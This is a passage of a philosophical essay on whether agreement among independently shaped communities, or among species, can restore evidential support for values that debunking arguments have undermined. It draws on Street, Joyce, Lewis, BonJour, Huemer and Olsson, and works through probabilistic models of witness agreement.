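# Does agreement between independently shaped populations count as evidence when each one's values have been debunked?

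## What debunking takes away and how agreement might restore it

In philosophy, a debunking argument is one that a belief loses its support because the process that produced it did not depend on whether the belief is true. Philosophers have long made such arguments about religion and, especially since the 2000s, about morality, usually considering one group at a time. A further question is whether agreement counts as evidence when several groups, each with its own history, have all lost their grounds for trusting their values and then turn out to share them.

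Three hypothetical communities live in separate, remote valleys. In each, the founders decided what the children would care about before any were born there. They chose the stories, handed out rewards and punishments, and sent away anyone who didn't accept the teaching. Four generations later, the people of each valley are certain that a good life means holding the harvest in common and never lying to a neighbour. If someone tells a woman from one valley that her founders could have made her just as certain of something else, she may start to doubt her values. Then a traveller reports that the other two valleys, with different founders and methods, ended up with the same values as hers. Should this agreement reassure her?

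### Two debunking arguments from evolution

Most debunking arguments about morality have two premises. The causal premise is that a moral belief results from some process, usually natural selection. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it favours certain beliefs for their effects, whether or not they are true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, which criticises such arguments, presents them this way. The debunker concludes that the belief is unjustified, at least if it aims at truths that don't depend on anyone's mind.

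The two best-known versions both date from 2006. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) observed that people nearly everywhere value what helped their ancestors reproduce, such as their own survival and their children's. If humans had evolved more like lions, she argued, men might feel called upon to kill another man's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Her argument was aimed at realists, who believe that facts about value exist independently of what anyone values. If natural selection had nothing to do with those facts, she argued, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists may reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the facts. Street answered that it is simpler, and explains more, to say that creatures drawn to feed their young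 leave more descendants, whether or not the young are in fact valuable. She also argued that careful reflection cannot solve the problem, because people can only test some of their values against others, and selection has influenced them all.

Richard Joyce's version of the debunking argument, in *The Evolution of Morality*, compares moral beliefs to a belief produced by a pill. Sinclair quotes the passage in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* before attacking the argument. In Joyce's example, you have gone through life believing that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and you learn that somebody once slipped you a pill that produces exactly that belief. The discovery takes away your reason for confidence in the belief, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. Joyce held that evolution has left everyone in this position about right and wrong, because the best account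 of where moral judgements come from doesn't depend on their being true.

Joyce used the pill only as a comparison for evolution, but it fits the valleys even better, because in his example somebody administered it on purpose. Street explicitly claimed that one can build her dilemma from any cause of our values, provided that the cause shaped enough of them and that the best explanation of how it worked doesn't require independent moral truths. Founders can shape values more thoroughly than natural selection, which by Street's account acts on considered values only indirectly, through basic tendencies that culture and reflection then modify. It is harder to judge whether moral truth plays a part in the explanation. Unlike natural selection, founders have opinions about ethics, and if they chose their values after thinking hard about how people ought to live, moral truth may have influenced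 what they taught. The debunker will then ask where the founders got their own convictions, but doesn't need to ask this if the founders only wanted people who would be easy to govern.

Many philosophers think these arguments fail even against evolved values. Lecture notes from Harvard University (2022) use mathematics as an example. Humans presumably evolved to make mathematical judgements because doing so helped them reproduce, but it doesn't follow that they evolved to make them whether or not they were true. Debunkers therefore need to say how morality differs from mathematics. Sinclair describes the usual answer, that an ability to judge where the boulders are helps a creature partly because it keeps track of boulders, whereas moral judgement, on Joyce's account, helps only because it makes people cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*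 raises a different doubt. Someone who thinks human trafficking is wrong can cite the suffering it causes and the rights it violates, and these may simply be the reasons it is wrong, grasped by ordinary reasoning. The evolutionary story also has weak points. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* reviews studies in which people from different cultures drew the line between morality and mere convention in different places, which fits badly with Joyce's idea of an evolved moral sense.

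These replies are serious, but if they succeed, each valley keeps its original grounds and agreement has nothing to restore. Only the case in which they fail matters here.

### Contingency and insensitivity

The woman in the valley could mean either of two things by her doubt, and people often confuse them. One is contingency, the complaint that a population would have held other values had its history gone differently. For example, a man may find it rude to eat with his fingers but know he would find it polite had he grown up in his wife's home town. The other is insensitivity, the complaint that a population would have held the same values even if they were false. A bathroom scale stuck at seventy kilos has this fault. Its owner may well weigh seventy kilos, but the scale would show that figure whatever its owner weighed.

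A belief can invite one complaint without the other. The stuck scale gives the same reading every morning whatever its owner did the day before, so the reading isn't contingent on the owner's history. And many contingent beliefs are well supported. A student who took geology only because the drawing class was full learned the age of the Earth by accident, but that doesn't weaken the evidence for it. Joyce's pill invites both complaints, because he imagines a second pill that produces the opposite belief, and either pill would work no matter who had won the battle.

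Agreement seems to bear very differently on contingency and insensitivity. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, proposed that if contingency ever gives us a reason to doubt a belief, the reason lies in disagreement. On that view, the man at the dinner table should worry because his in-laws, who are no worse placed to judge than he is, think otherwise. Learning that different histories led to the same values would then directly remove some of the worry. Agreement seems to do less against insensitivity, since three scales stuck at seventy would agree perfectly whatever they weighed.

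Philosophers disagree about how far insensitivity supports debunking. Sinclair considers the judgement that Jones acts wrongly in torturing someone, which an observer makes partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. If the agony is what makes the act wrong, then if the act had not been wrong, it would not have caused that agony, and the observer would not have condemned it. So the judgement does respond to moral truth, whatever the origin of the capacity to make it. Sinclair admits that using a moral assumption to defend a moral judgement is somewhat unsettling, but thinks it fair because the debunker has the burden of proof. It is also difficult to work out what people would have believed if cruelty had been morally acceptable.

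### Four explanations of agreement

Whether the traveller's news should count as evidence for the woman depends on why the valleys agree. *Consensus Gentium* (Kelly 2011) proposes that we treat any argument from agreement as an inference to the best explanation. If most of a group believes something, that justifies us in believing it only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why they do. In Kelly's running example, ten people work out a difficult sum separately and all get 138, and the best explanation is that 138 is the answer. If nine of them had copied from the tenth, the ten answers would be no better evidence than one.

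Four explanations cover most of the ground. Agreement comes from contact when one population influenced another, as when a pedlar carried one valley's songs and sayings over the pass. It comes from a common source when the populations, or their designers, inherited the same material. Perhaps all three sets of founders grew up on the same book of sermons. Common pressure means that separate populations faced the same practical problem and found the same solution, whether or not it is morally correct; where the growing season is short, a community that hoards its grain may not last. Or the populations may each have recognised a truth, and value sharing because sharing is good. Kelly has a case for each. Besides the sum, copied or honestly worked, he mentions the suspicion that scientists agree because they all trained in the same paradigm, and he imagines a world in which everyone is born believing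 in God because the belief once gave their ancestors an advantage. (Coincidence is possible as well, and how far one can discount it is a matter for the probability theory of agreeing witnesses.)

Only common recognition of a truth supports the shared belief, because only then does the truth help explain why people hold it. The rival explanations don't show that the belief is false. One valley's founders may have been wise and the other valleys may have copied them, but then the belief rests on those founders alone, and the number of valleys that agree adds no further support. If common pressure explains the agreement, the woman learns that sharing grain keeps communities alive, which is worth knowing but is not yet a moral conclusion.

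All four explanations can look the same, because in every case people hold the same values with the same conviction and would honestly report that they can see them to be right. Contact leaves little trace once everyone has forgotten the pedlar. A common source may lie further back than anyone thinks to look, in whatever the founders read as children. Common pressure is the hardest to tell from recognition, because under common pressure the populations really did reach their values separately. A traveller who established that nobody copied and that the founders had no books in common still couldn't tell which of these two explained the agreement. Worse for the woman, Kelly adds that a plausible rival explanation can remove much of the support an agreement provides, even before anyone has produced evidence that the rival is correct.

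### The argument from universal consent

People have argued from agreement, or *consensus gentium* ("the consent of the peoples"), since antiquity, mostly about the gods. Kelly finds an explicit statement of the argument in Plato's *Laws*, and Meierding's *The Consensus Gentium Argument* (1998) points to Cicero's *De Natura Deorum*. In a letter quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God*, Seneca inferred that gods exist from a sentiment implanted in the human mind, and added that no nation had ever been so far outside law and civilisation as to deny them. The theologian Richard Hooker applied the argument to morality, appealing to the common agreement of humankind to show that certain moral principles are immediately and evidently binding.

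John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, disputed the premise. He thought it would be hard to name a moral rule that people accept as generally and readily as they accept that what is, is. He was arguing against the doctrine that such rules are innate, and one can doubt that doctrine and still think some moral rules are true. Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay* notes that he had in mind lists of innate principles like Lord Herbert's, and that he pointed to cultures whose members disavow moral principles openly and without remorse. His separate objection to the argument for God was that an idea can be universal without being innate, as the ideas of the sun and of heat are. The sun example also gives some support to the other side, because everyone has an idea of the sun from having seen it, and that kind of explanation makes agreement good evidence.

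John Stuart Mill allowed common opinion a certain presumption of truth, which an opponent must rebut by naming some other real or possible cause of its popularity. Debunkers name such a cause. Mill was harder on inborn beliefs, because the only reason he could find for trusting them was that God would not deceive his creatures, and in an argument for God's existence this assumes the conclusion. Kelly reaches a similar view by comparing two imaginary worlds, one where people acquire their belief in God from experience and one where everyone is born with it. Kelly considers agreement better evidence in the first world, since inborn belief is open to an evolutionary debunking.

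Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874) that when two people's judgements conflict, at least one of them is wrong. If one person has no more reason to suspect the error in the other's mind than in her own, she should become neutral, at least for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a similar test from Sarah McGrath, who argued in 2008 that your belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think them mistaken than yourself. Her argument concerned contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. It mostly doesn't affect near-universal convictions, such as the belief that pain is bad.

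Sidgwick treated the absence of conflict between judges as necessary for certainty, but did not suggest it was sufficient. If a belief passes his test, there is one fewer reason to doubt it. Kelly goes further, at least for arithmetic, and holds that someone who learns that the others got her answer should become more confident in it. But the people in Kelly's example can all do arithmetic, and Sidgwick's judges also have some competence to compare. Populations whose values have been debunked may be equal only in that none can point to any competence, so neither Sidgwick's test nor Kelly's example settles how much their agreement counts as evidence.

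### Realism and antirealism

The nature of moral truth also matters. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it after unlimited reflection. Antirealists deny this. Some think there are no moral truths, while others, including Street, think truths about value depend on what people value. On the constructivist view Street uses as an illustration, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has one would survive after she brought all her values into balance with one another. She can still be wrong, since a prejudice against outsiders might not survive that scrutiny, but the standard comes from her own attitudes.

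Street presented her dilemma as an argument against realism, and debunking threatens realists most. A constructivist can accept whatever scientists discover about the origin of our values, because she thinks there are no independent evaluative truths that those values could have failed to match. The significance of agreement also depends on which view one holds. To a realist, three valleys with the same values may resemble three observers who report the same star, while a constructivist sees three peoples with similar attitudes. On the constructivist view, the woman might learn from the others where her own reflection is likely to lead, but not that all three have discovered something that exists independently of them.

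On one kind of moral realism, people who agree because they faced the same pressures can also be recognizing moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolution, David Copp grounds moral truth in the rules that would let a society meet its basic needs, including stable cooperation. If he is right, people in valleys who share grain because their societies would otherwise collapse are getting morality roughly right. Street replied that Copp's theory seems plausible to us only because the same evolutionary influences shaped both the moral beliefs in question and the intuitions behind the theory.

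Realists have used agreement as evidence for realism itself. Michael Smith's example is slavery, which people once debated intensely and now debate much less. John Mackie argued that people's moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement points out that if a similar theory also explains the convergence better than realism does, the convergence doesn't support realism.

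The realist therefore has the most to lose from debunking and the most to gain from agreement. Suppose that each valley's founders would have instilled the values they did whether or not those values were correct, and that nobody in any valley can offer grounds for them that don't lead back to the founders. Does learning that all three valleys agree give the woman any reason to believe what she believed before? If it can, how separate must the valleys have been, and how weak must the other explanations for their agreement be?

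## Witnesses who have no credibility of their own

Two American philosophers disagreed about a question much like the woman's, but about memory and perception rather than morals. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Nobody would put much trust in any one of them, but there are so many false stories to tell that several false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing marbles from a very large lot and getting the only white one every time. He concluded that agreement can make a story highly probable even if each report counts for little and the story seemed unlikely beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes both this example and Lewis's condition that each report must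 have some credibility of its own, however slight, or no amount of agreement will produce any.

Laurence BonJour used Lewis's example to argue against the condition that witnesses need some initial credibility. He was then defending coherentism, the view that beliefs become justified by fitting together and that none is justified on its own. In *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), he wrote that Lewis's example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that as long as the witnesses really are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. In the rest of the passage, which Roche quotes in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, BonJour said that this works even with habitual liars.

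If BonJour was right, populations whose values have each lost all support could regain it by agreeing, but if Lewis was right, agreement among even a thousand such populations would provide no evidence about how to live.

### The proof

A source's individual credibility is how much its report, taken alone, raises the probability of the claim it reports. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the report is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the source has no individual credibility. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by the ratio gives the odds after the report. For example, a prior probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 9 would bring the claim to even odds.

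Combining several reports takes one more assumption. Two sources have conditional independence if, given that the claim is true, one source's report makes the other's neither more nor less likely, and the same holds given that the claim is false. Each report then multiplies the odds again. After n reports that each have the ratio L,

odds after n reports = prior odds × Lⁿ.

If L is 1, then Lⁿ is 1 for any n, so the odds never change. Michael Huemer published a proof of this for two witnesses in 1997. Olsson's *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (2002) gives a more general proof that also covers witnesses who report different facts. Olsson and Shogenji judged Lewis's condition essentially correct in *Can we trust our memories?* (2004).

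Lewis was right that witnesses with only a little credibility can add up to a strong case. Suppose that L is 1.5. One report raises a claim's probability from 10% to 14%, and two raise it to 20%. Ten reports multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which turns 1 to 9 into 6.4 to 1, a probability of about 86%. But Lewis also thought that nobody needs to know how credible each report is to begin with, and Olsson objected to this. If L were 1.01, it would take about four hundred reports to reach the same 86%. Someone who knows only that L is greater than 1 can't tell whether ten agreeing valleys are strong evidence or almost none.

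Olsson defended the proof against a possible complaint from BonJour's defenders that it demands too much independence. He said that people ordinarily want conditional independence from witnesses, meaning that each responds only to the facts and not to what the others say. Such reports can still be related. If two neighbours look out at the same street and one says it is raining, you will expect the other to say so too, because it is probably raining. Lewis had asked for less. He required only that, if the story is false, one witness's telling it should not make the other more likely to tell it, and he said nothing about what happens if the story is true. That definition is too weak to support his own condition, and Huemer later made use of the same gap.

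The Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result about yes-or-no votes in 1785. If each juror is right 60% of the time and the jurors are conditionally independent, the majority of an 11-person jury is right about 75% of the time and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%, approaching 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is no better than a coin flip, neither is the majority, whatever the jury's size. If each juror is worse than a coin flip, the majority of a large jury is almost always wrong. A juror who is right 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, which is the 1.5 of the last example. On these assumptions, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a vote of 55 to 45 is as strong as a vote of 10 to 0.

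### Twenty witnesses against Smith

The negative result can seem absurd. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Twenty witnesses who have never conferred all name Smith. If none of them has any individual credibility, the probability that Smith did it is still 10%. Yet it seems very unlikely that twenty people who could have named anyone would all pick Smith by accident.

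Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji traced the puzzle to a mistake about what having no credibility means. A witness with no credibility in this case must be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, but most people imagine one who is equally likely to be either. Such a witness would name Smith half the time if Smith is guilty, but only one time in eighteen if Smith is innocent, because a liar has nine wrong names to choose from. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a single report raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 10% to 50%. Twenty witnesses who really have no credibility are as unlikely to all be truth-tellers as they are to all tell the same lie, and every extra witness makes both explanations ten times less likely.

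This makes BonJour's remark about liars more plausible. Roche suggests that BonJour counted a witness as lacking credibility if the witness's word left the claim at 50%, and as having negative credibility if it left the claim below that. Suppose a witness's word raises the probability of the claim about Smith from 10% to only 30%. The witness is still probably wrong, but the likelihood ratio is almost 4, and three such independent witnesses would raise the probability to about 86%. If that is what BonJour meant, he and Lewis may not have disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unusual way to define credibility and says it may be more charitable not to read BonJour this way.

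### Huemer's reply to his own proof

Huemer, who has also argued for moral realism from moral progress, later decided that his proof had not refuted coherentism, though he still finds the view implausible. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (Huemer 2011) he gives up conditional independence. The purpose of that assumption was to exclude a second witness who asks the first what he is going to say and then repeats it, and a weaker assumption would exclude such a witness just as well. Write W1 and W2 for the two witnesses' assertions of a claim A. What the coherentist needs is

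P(W2 | W1, A) > P(W2 | W1, not-A).

This means that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to assert it too if A is true than if it is false. That is enough for their agreement to raise the odds of A. The first report leaves the odds unchanged, since it has no credibility, but the second multiplies them by the left side of the inequality divided by the right, which is more than 1.

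Two reports that are worthless on their own can still satisfy the condition if nobody knows whether the sources are reliable, and the sources are either all reliable or all unreliable.

Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. There is a 1/9 chance that the sources are all reliable, meaning each is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. There is an 8/9 chance that they are all unreliable, meaning each always gives a wrong answer, with every wrong answer equally likely. One source gives answer A. If A is right, the chance of this report is 1/9 × 0.9, or 0.1. If A is wrong, the report could come from a reliable source making an error (1/9 × 1/90) or from an unreliable source (8/9 × 1/9), for a total chance of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability of A stays at 10%.

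Now a second source gives the same answer. If A is right, the chance of both reports is 1/9 × 0.9², or 0.09. If A is wrong, it is 1/9 × (1/90)² + 8/9 × (1/9)², or about 0.011. The ratio is about 8.2, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 0.91 to 1, so the probability of A rises to about 48%. With three agreeing sources, the two chances are 0.081 and about 0.0012, the ratio is about 66, and the probability of A reaches 88%.

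The agreement is informative because the sources are either all reliable or all unreliable. Sources that are always wrong would seldom give the same wrong answer, so a match suggests that these are reliable. With Huemer's numbers, once the first source has reported A, the second repeats it with a probability of 0.9 if A is right and only about 0.11 if A is wrong. The witnesses against Smith were different because each one's honesty was independent of the others'. If the 1/9 chance of being reliable applied to each source separately, conditional independence would return and A would stay at 10% however many sources agreed.

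The example assumes that unreliable sources scatter. Suppose instead that, if the sources are unreliable, there is a 50% chance that something pushed them all to the same wrong answer, which could be any of the nine. One report still leaves A at 10%. Ignoring the reliable sources' slips, which are too rare to matter, the chance that two reports match on A if A is wrong is about 4/9 × 1/81 + 4/9 × 1/9, or 0.055, five times the earlier figure. The ratio falls to 1.6, and A reaches only about 15%. A third source adds nothing, because sources pushed to the same answer agree no matter how many there are.

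| Sources that all give answer A | Unreliable sources scatter | One-half chance of a shared wrong answer | Each source's reliability is separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 48% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 15% | 10% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 8% | 10% |

Ten unanimous sources are worse than none when a shared push is a real possibility. Reliable sources are right only nine times in ten, so at least one in a group of ten would usually dissent, and unanimity begins to look like the effect of the push. Even a small suspicion of a push weakens the evidence. If the chance of a shared push is one in ten rather than one in two, three agreeing sources take A to 45% instead of 88%.

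### An odd consequence and a repair

Huemer found that his condition has a consequence coherentists wouldn't want. If neither report has any credibility alone and the two together support A, then two witnesses who both fail to assert A also support it. In the ten-answer example (with scattering), the chance that neither of two sources gives A is 0.89 if A is right and about 0.81 if it is wrong, so when neither gives A, its probability rises from 10% to about 11%. That makes sense here, because unreliable sources never give the right answer, so an answer they don't give is slightly more likely to be right. It makes less sense in a courtroom, where two witnesses' failure to accuse a suspect shouldn't count as evidence against him.

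Huemer suggests that the trouble lies in how he had defined having no credibility alone. He had taken it to mean that one witness's assertion leaves the probability of A unchanged. It would be better, he thinks, to say that one witness's assertion leaves it unchanged when the other witness does not assert A:

P(A | W1, not-W2) = P(A | W2, not-W1) = P(A).

With this definition, agreement can support A and the odd consequence disappears. But anyone who adopts it must concede to Lewis that these witnesses do have individual credibility in the sense he cared about. Suppose the first witness has asserted A and nobody has yet heard from the second. If the second concurs, the probability of A will be higher than it was before either spoke. If the second does not, it will be the same as it was then. The average of the two is higher than the starting probability, so the first report is already some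 evidence for A.

The original condition doesn't make that concession, but it still needs a defense. When Huemer (2006) first noted this way out, in a review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, he remarked that it is no clearer how a coherentist could justify the condition than how one could justify assuming credible, independent witnesses. The ten-answer example has the same weakness, since it works by stipulating a real chance that the sources are reliable and specifying how they go wrong if they aren't.

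Ted Poston defends BonJour differently. In *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston 2021), he recalls seeing an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said it was a snake. The children were always pretending to see animals, so none of these events alone made Poston suspect anything. Together they made him empty the room, and he found a snake. He explains this by saying that agreement can change which reports count as evidence. Some critics answered that an ideal reasoner would have become very slightly more suspicious each time. Poston replied that reasonable people take some things for granted until enough evidence accumulates. Under the ordinary rules of probability, someone completely certain that a coin is fair could never learn otherwise, even after 723 heads in 1,000 flips, but any sensible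 person would reconsider.

Poston's coin is a good model for a woman who has accepted a debunking argument with complete certainty. Perhaps the traveller's news should make her reconsider whether her founders ignored moral truth. But 723 heads is so surprising because a fair coin almost never produces it. Finding the same values in three valleys is that surprising only if nothing other than moral truth is likely to have made them agree.

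In a companion paper, *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021), Poston replaces ordinary probability with the philosopher Paul Thagard's method, which scores hypotheses by how well they fit with the evidence and with one another. Given one report from an unknown witness, the hypotheses that the witness is truthful and that the witness is misleading tie with two points each. Once a second witness gives the same report, truthfulness scores higher, as BonJour expected. However, Poston also counts as evidence that no one has observed any contact between the witnesses, so even in his model the result doesn't depend on agreement alone.

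### Yes-or-no questions

Lewis's false witnesses had a very large number of stories to choose from. When there are only two possible answers, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, so agreement is much weaker evidence.

If sources are each right 60% of the time and conditionally independent, their agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. On a yes-or-no question with even odds, one report raises an answer's probability to 60%, and two matching reports raise it to 69%. On a question with ten equally likely answers, where errors scatter evenly, one report also raises it to 60%, but two raise it to 95%. The likelihood ratio for each report is 1.5 in the first case and 13.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4/9) in the second. A measure of agreement that Shogenji proposed in 1999 also gives a higher score when there are more possible answers. It scores n matching reports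 of a claim A as 1/P(A)ⁿ⁻¹, so three sources that agree score 100 on the ten-answer question and 4 on the yes-or-no question. The claim can still be false when the score is high, because the score measures only how striking the agreement is.

Agreement between sources with no individual credibility is even weaker evidence on yes-or-no questions. Let *a* be the sources' unknown accuracy, and assume it is the same whichever answer is right. If a single report is worthless, *a* must average one half over all the possibilities. The probability of two matching reports is then the average of *a*² if their answer is right and the average of (1 − *a*)² if it is wrong. These averages are equal, because (1 − *a*)² = 1 − 2*a* + *a*² and 2*a* averages 1. A second agreeing source therefore adds nothing, however the probabilities are spread over the possible values of *a*. A third can even make the answer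 less likely. If there is a 5/9 chance that all the sources are 90% accurate and a 4/9 chance that they are always wrong, three agreeing reports lower the probability of their answer from 50% to about 48%, because sources that are always wrong never disagree.

It therefore matters how many other moral codes the valleys could have ended up with. "Is it wrong to lie to a neighbour?" has only two answers, so it is not remarkable if three valleys all say yes. It would be more remarkable if they also agreed on when a promise lapses and what a thief's children owe the victim. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that the negative results do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Two bystanders who both mention the robber's green scarf, unprompted, have probably seen the robber. But shared details can also be evidence of copying. If all three valleys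 excused lies told on the seventh day of the month, the woman would have more reason to look for the pedlar, or for the book the founders shared, than to conclude that lying is permissible on that day.

### The effective number of sources

Most real sources are only partly independent of one another. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources gives as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains that one can find that number by comparing the error left after consulting the correlated experts with the error left after consulting independent ones.

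The simplest case has n sources that each estimate a quantity with the same error variance, and whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another. If the errors were independent, the variance of the average estimate would be the single-source variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because the part of the error that the sources share doesn't cancel out. The effective number of sources is therefore

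n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This equals n when r is 0, and when r is 1 it equals 1 however many sources there are. In between, it never exceeds 1/r. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.1 count as about five independent ones, and a hundred count as about nine. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, mentions research that found an average correlation of 0.6 between managers' sales forecasts. At that level, ten managers count as 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand count as barely more. A few sources with different weaknesses can easily provide more evidence than many with the same weakness.

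The formula requires r, the correlation between the sources' errors, which is different from how often they agree. Two perfect sources, for example, always agree but have no errors to correlate. Forecasters' errors can be measured once the sales figures are in, and researchers can measure how often language models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. Ethics has no known answers to check against, so anyone who applies the formula to moral beliefs has to guess r from what they know of the populations' histories, or use an estimate from subjects where errors can be measured.

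### What the debunker has to show

If a debunker can prove that every population's values are insensitive to the truth, each population has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no chance remains that any of them is reliable. Huemer's reply does not help in that case. Agreement among three valleys, or three thousand, does not change the probability that the shared belief is true. Joyce's pill would have this effect if we were sure that everyone had swallowed it.

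Often the debunker shows only that a population has no independent reason to trust the process that shaped it. The woman doesn't know whether her founders cared about moral truth or could have recognised it. Because she can't rule out that they did both, agreement can still raise her confidence. Olsson's later model of the witness case, which Poston sets out, shows that even a small chance of reliability is enough. In this model two witnesses either both saw the crime and report it correctly, or both name a suspect at random. A single report is worthless only if we are certain that they are guessing. With ten suspects and a 5% chance that the witnesses saw the crime, one report raises the probability that the accused is guilty from 10% to 14.5%. Two reports that agree raise it to 41%, and a third agreeing witness of the same kind would raise it to 86%.

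BonJour's critics and defenders disagree about whether such a case supports him. Roche argues that the fair test of coherentism is how well agreement works as evidence when we don't know whether our sources are reliable. In a passage that Roche quotes, Olsson answered that if we treat reliability and unreliability as equally likely, and there are more than two possible answers, each report already has some credibility, which BonJour said it didn't need. The woman doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the news is useful to her on either view. She should worry more about where the numbers come from. Olsson and Shogenji found that the strong link between agreement and truth that Lewis wanted holds only if we assume the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely when we have no reason to rank them. A debunker needn't accept that rule, and may put the chance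 that the founders were tracking moral truth at far less than 5%.

She also has to ask whether the valleys are likely to be all reliable or all unreliable. If they are, agreement among three raises an answer's probability to 86%, but if the 5% chance of being reliable applies to each valley separately, it rises only to 28%. Even founders with different methods and motives may share one important uncertainty, which is whether human beings can discover moral truth by reflection at all. If they can, several valleys may have discovered it, and if they can't, none has. The histories that help her most are therefore different enough to rule out copying, but similar in whatever would have made the founders good judges of right and wrong.

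A debunker who can't show that the founders ignored the truth can still look for something that would have made them agree anyway. Suppose again that the three valleys are either all reliable or all unreliable, with a 5% chance that they are reliable. If there is also a 50% chance, given that they are unreliable, that the short growing season led all three to the same answer regardless of whether it was true, their agreement makes that answer only about 18% likely to be true.

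## Species with a different evolutionary history

Even if a traveller ruled out pedlars and shared books as links between the three valleys, the people there would still have a common source for their values, because they are all human. They have the same emotions and the same long childhood, and their distant ancestors lived in the same kind of groups. Removing that source would require comparing different species.

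Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man*, first published in 1871, that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. But he did not expect its conscience to be the same as ours. Animals admire different things, and he thought they might differ about right and wrong too. He gave the example of the hive-bee, which he admitted was extreme. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Such killing is useful to a hive, and Darwin supposed that workers came to hate their brothers, and queens their daughters, for that reason.

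Darwin's critics were alarmed, as Mogensen recounts in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics* (2014). A reviewer in the *Edinburgh Review* complained that Darwin had reduced the sense of right and wrong to a series of accidents, and the writer Frances Cobbe objected that he had made it the provincial prejudice of one little world. Henry Sidgwick was calmer, and felt sure that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. He was in effect predicting that intelligence would bring different species closer together on the ethics of killing. Darwin replied that many human societies had limited their populations by killing infant girls, so he doubted that a cleverer bee would be any gentler.

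### From bees to contingency

Debunkers still use cases like this one to argue that our values are contingent: we have them because of the branch of the tree of life we happen to be on, and another branch would have given us different ones. Street used lions, and the philosopher Michael Ruse used termites, which eat one another's faeces to recover the gut parasites they lose when they moult. Ruse wrote that if humans had evolved in a similar way, our highest ethical imperatives would have been very strange.

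Mogensen compares some human moral beliefs to a whale's tail. Natural selection explains why a whale has a tail that pushes water, but not why its flukes lie flat when a fish's tail stands upright. Flat flukes work no better than upright ones would. Whales have them because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. Similarly, he argues, some of what humans find obviously right reflects our ancestry rather than a need that every moral species would share.

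Mogensen adds that a difference in rules is worrying only when two species answer the same question differently and neither has made a factual mistake or reasoned badly. Termites might have elaborate duties about moulting, but humans have no view on those. He thinks humans already disagree with one another in the worrying way. In a 1954 study of Hopi ethics, the philosopher Richard Brandt found the Hopi more willing than white Americans to let birds suffer in games, although they were more inclined to think of animals as similar to people. In a 2010 experiment, rural Mayans in Mexico judged it no worse to cause harm by acting than by failing to act. They agreed that the person who acted was more responsible for causing the harm, but gave this no moral weight, whereas Mayans in towns did. If societies of one species can differ like this, species with different ways of living should differ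 more. Human rules also do much to restrain a drive for dominance, which some social animals, such as squirrel monkeys, hardly show within their groups.

Mogensen concedes that predicting what another lineage would have believed is more speculative than explaining what our own does believe. In 2014 the biologist Jeffrey Schloss went further, arguing that a moral sense can probably evolve only in a creature much like us, with high intelligence, a long and helpless infancy and lasting bonds between parents. A moral hive-bee may then be biologically impossible. If Schloss is right, contingency is much less of a threat to the realist. But the more tightly biology limits what a moral species can believe, the more of morality's content it seems to explain, and Street's argument against realism relies on biology explaining that content.

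### Three species that agree

Agreement between species has a similar drawback. Suppose that bees and octopuses had each become as intelligent as people, by separate routes, and that all three species condemned cruelty that serves no purpose except amusement. Suppose also that the species had never met, so contact could not explain their agreement. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had no opinions about cruelty, so the only possible common source would be some very old biological mechanisms.

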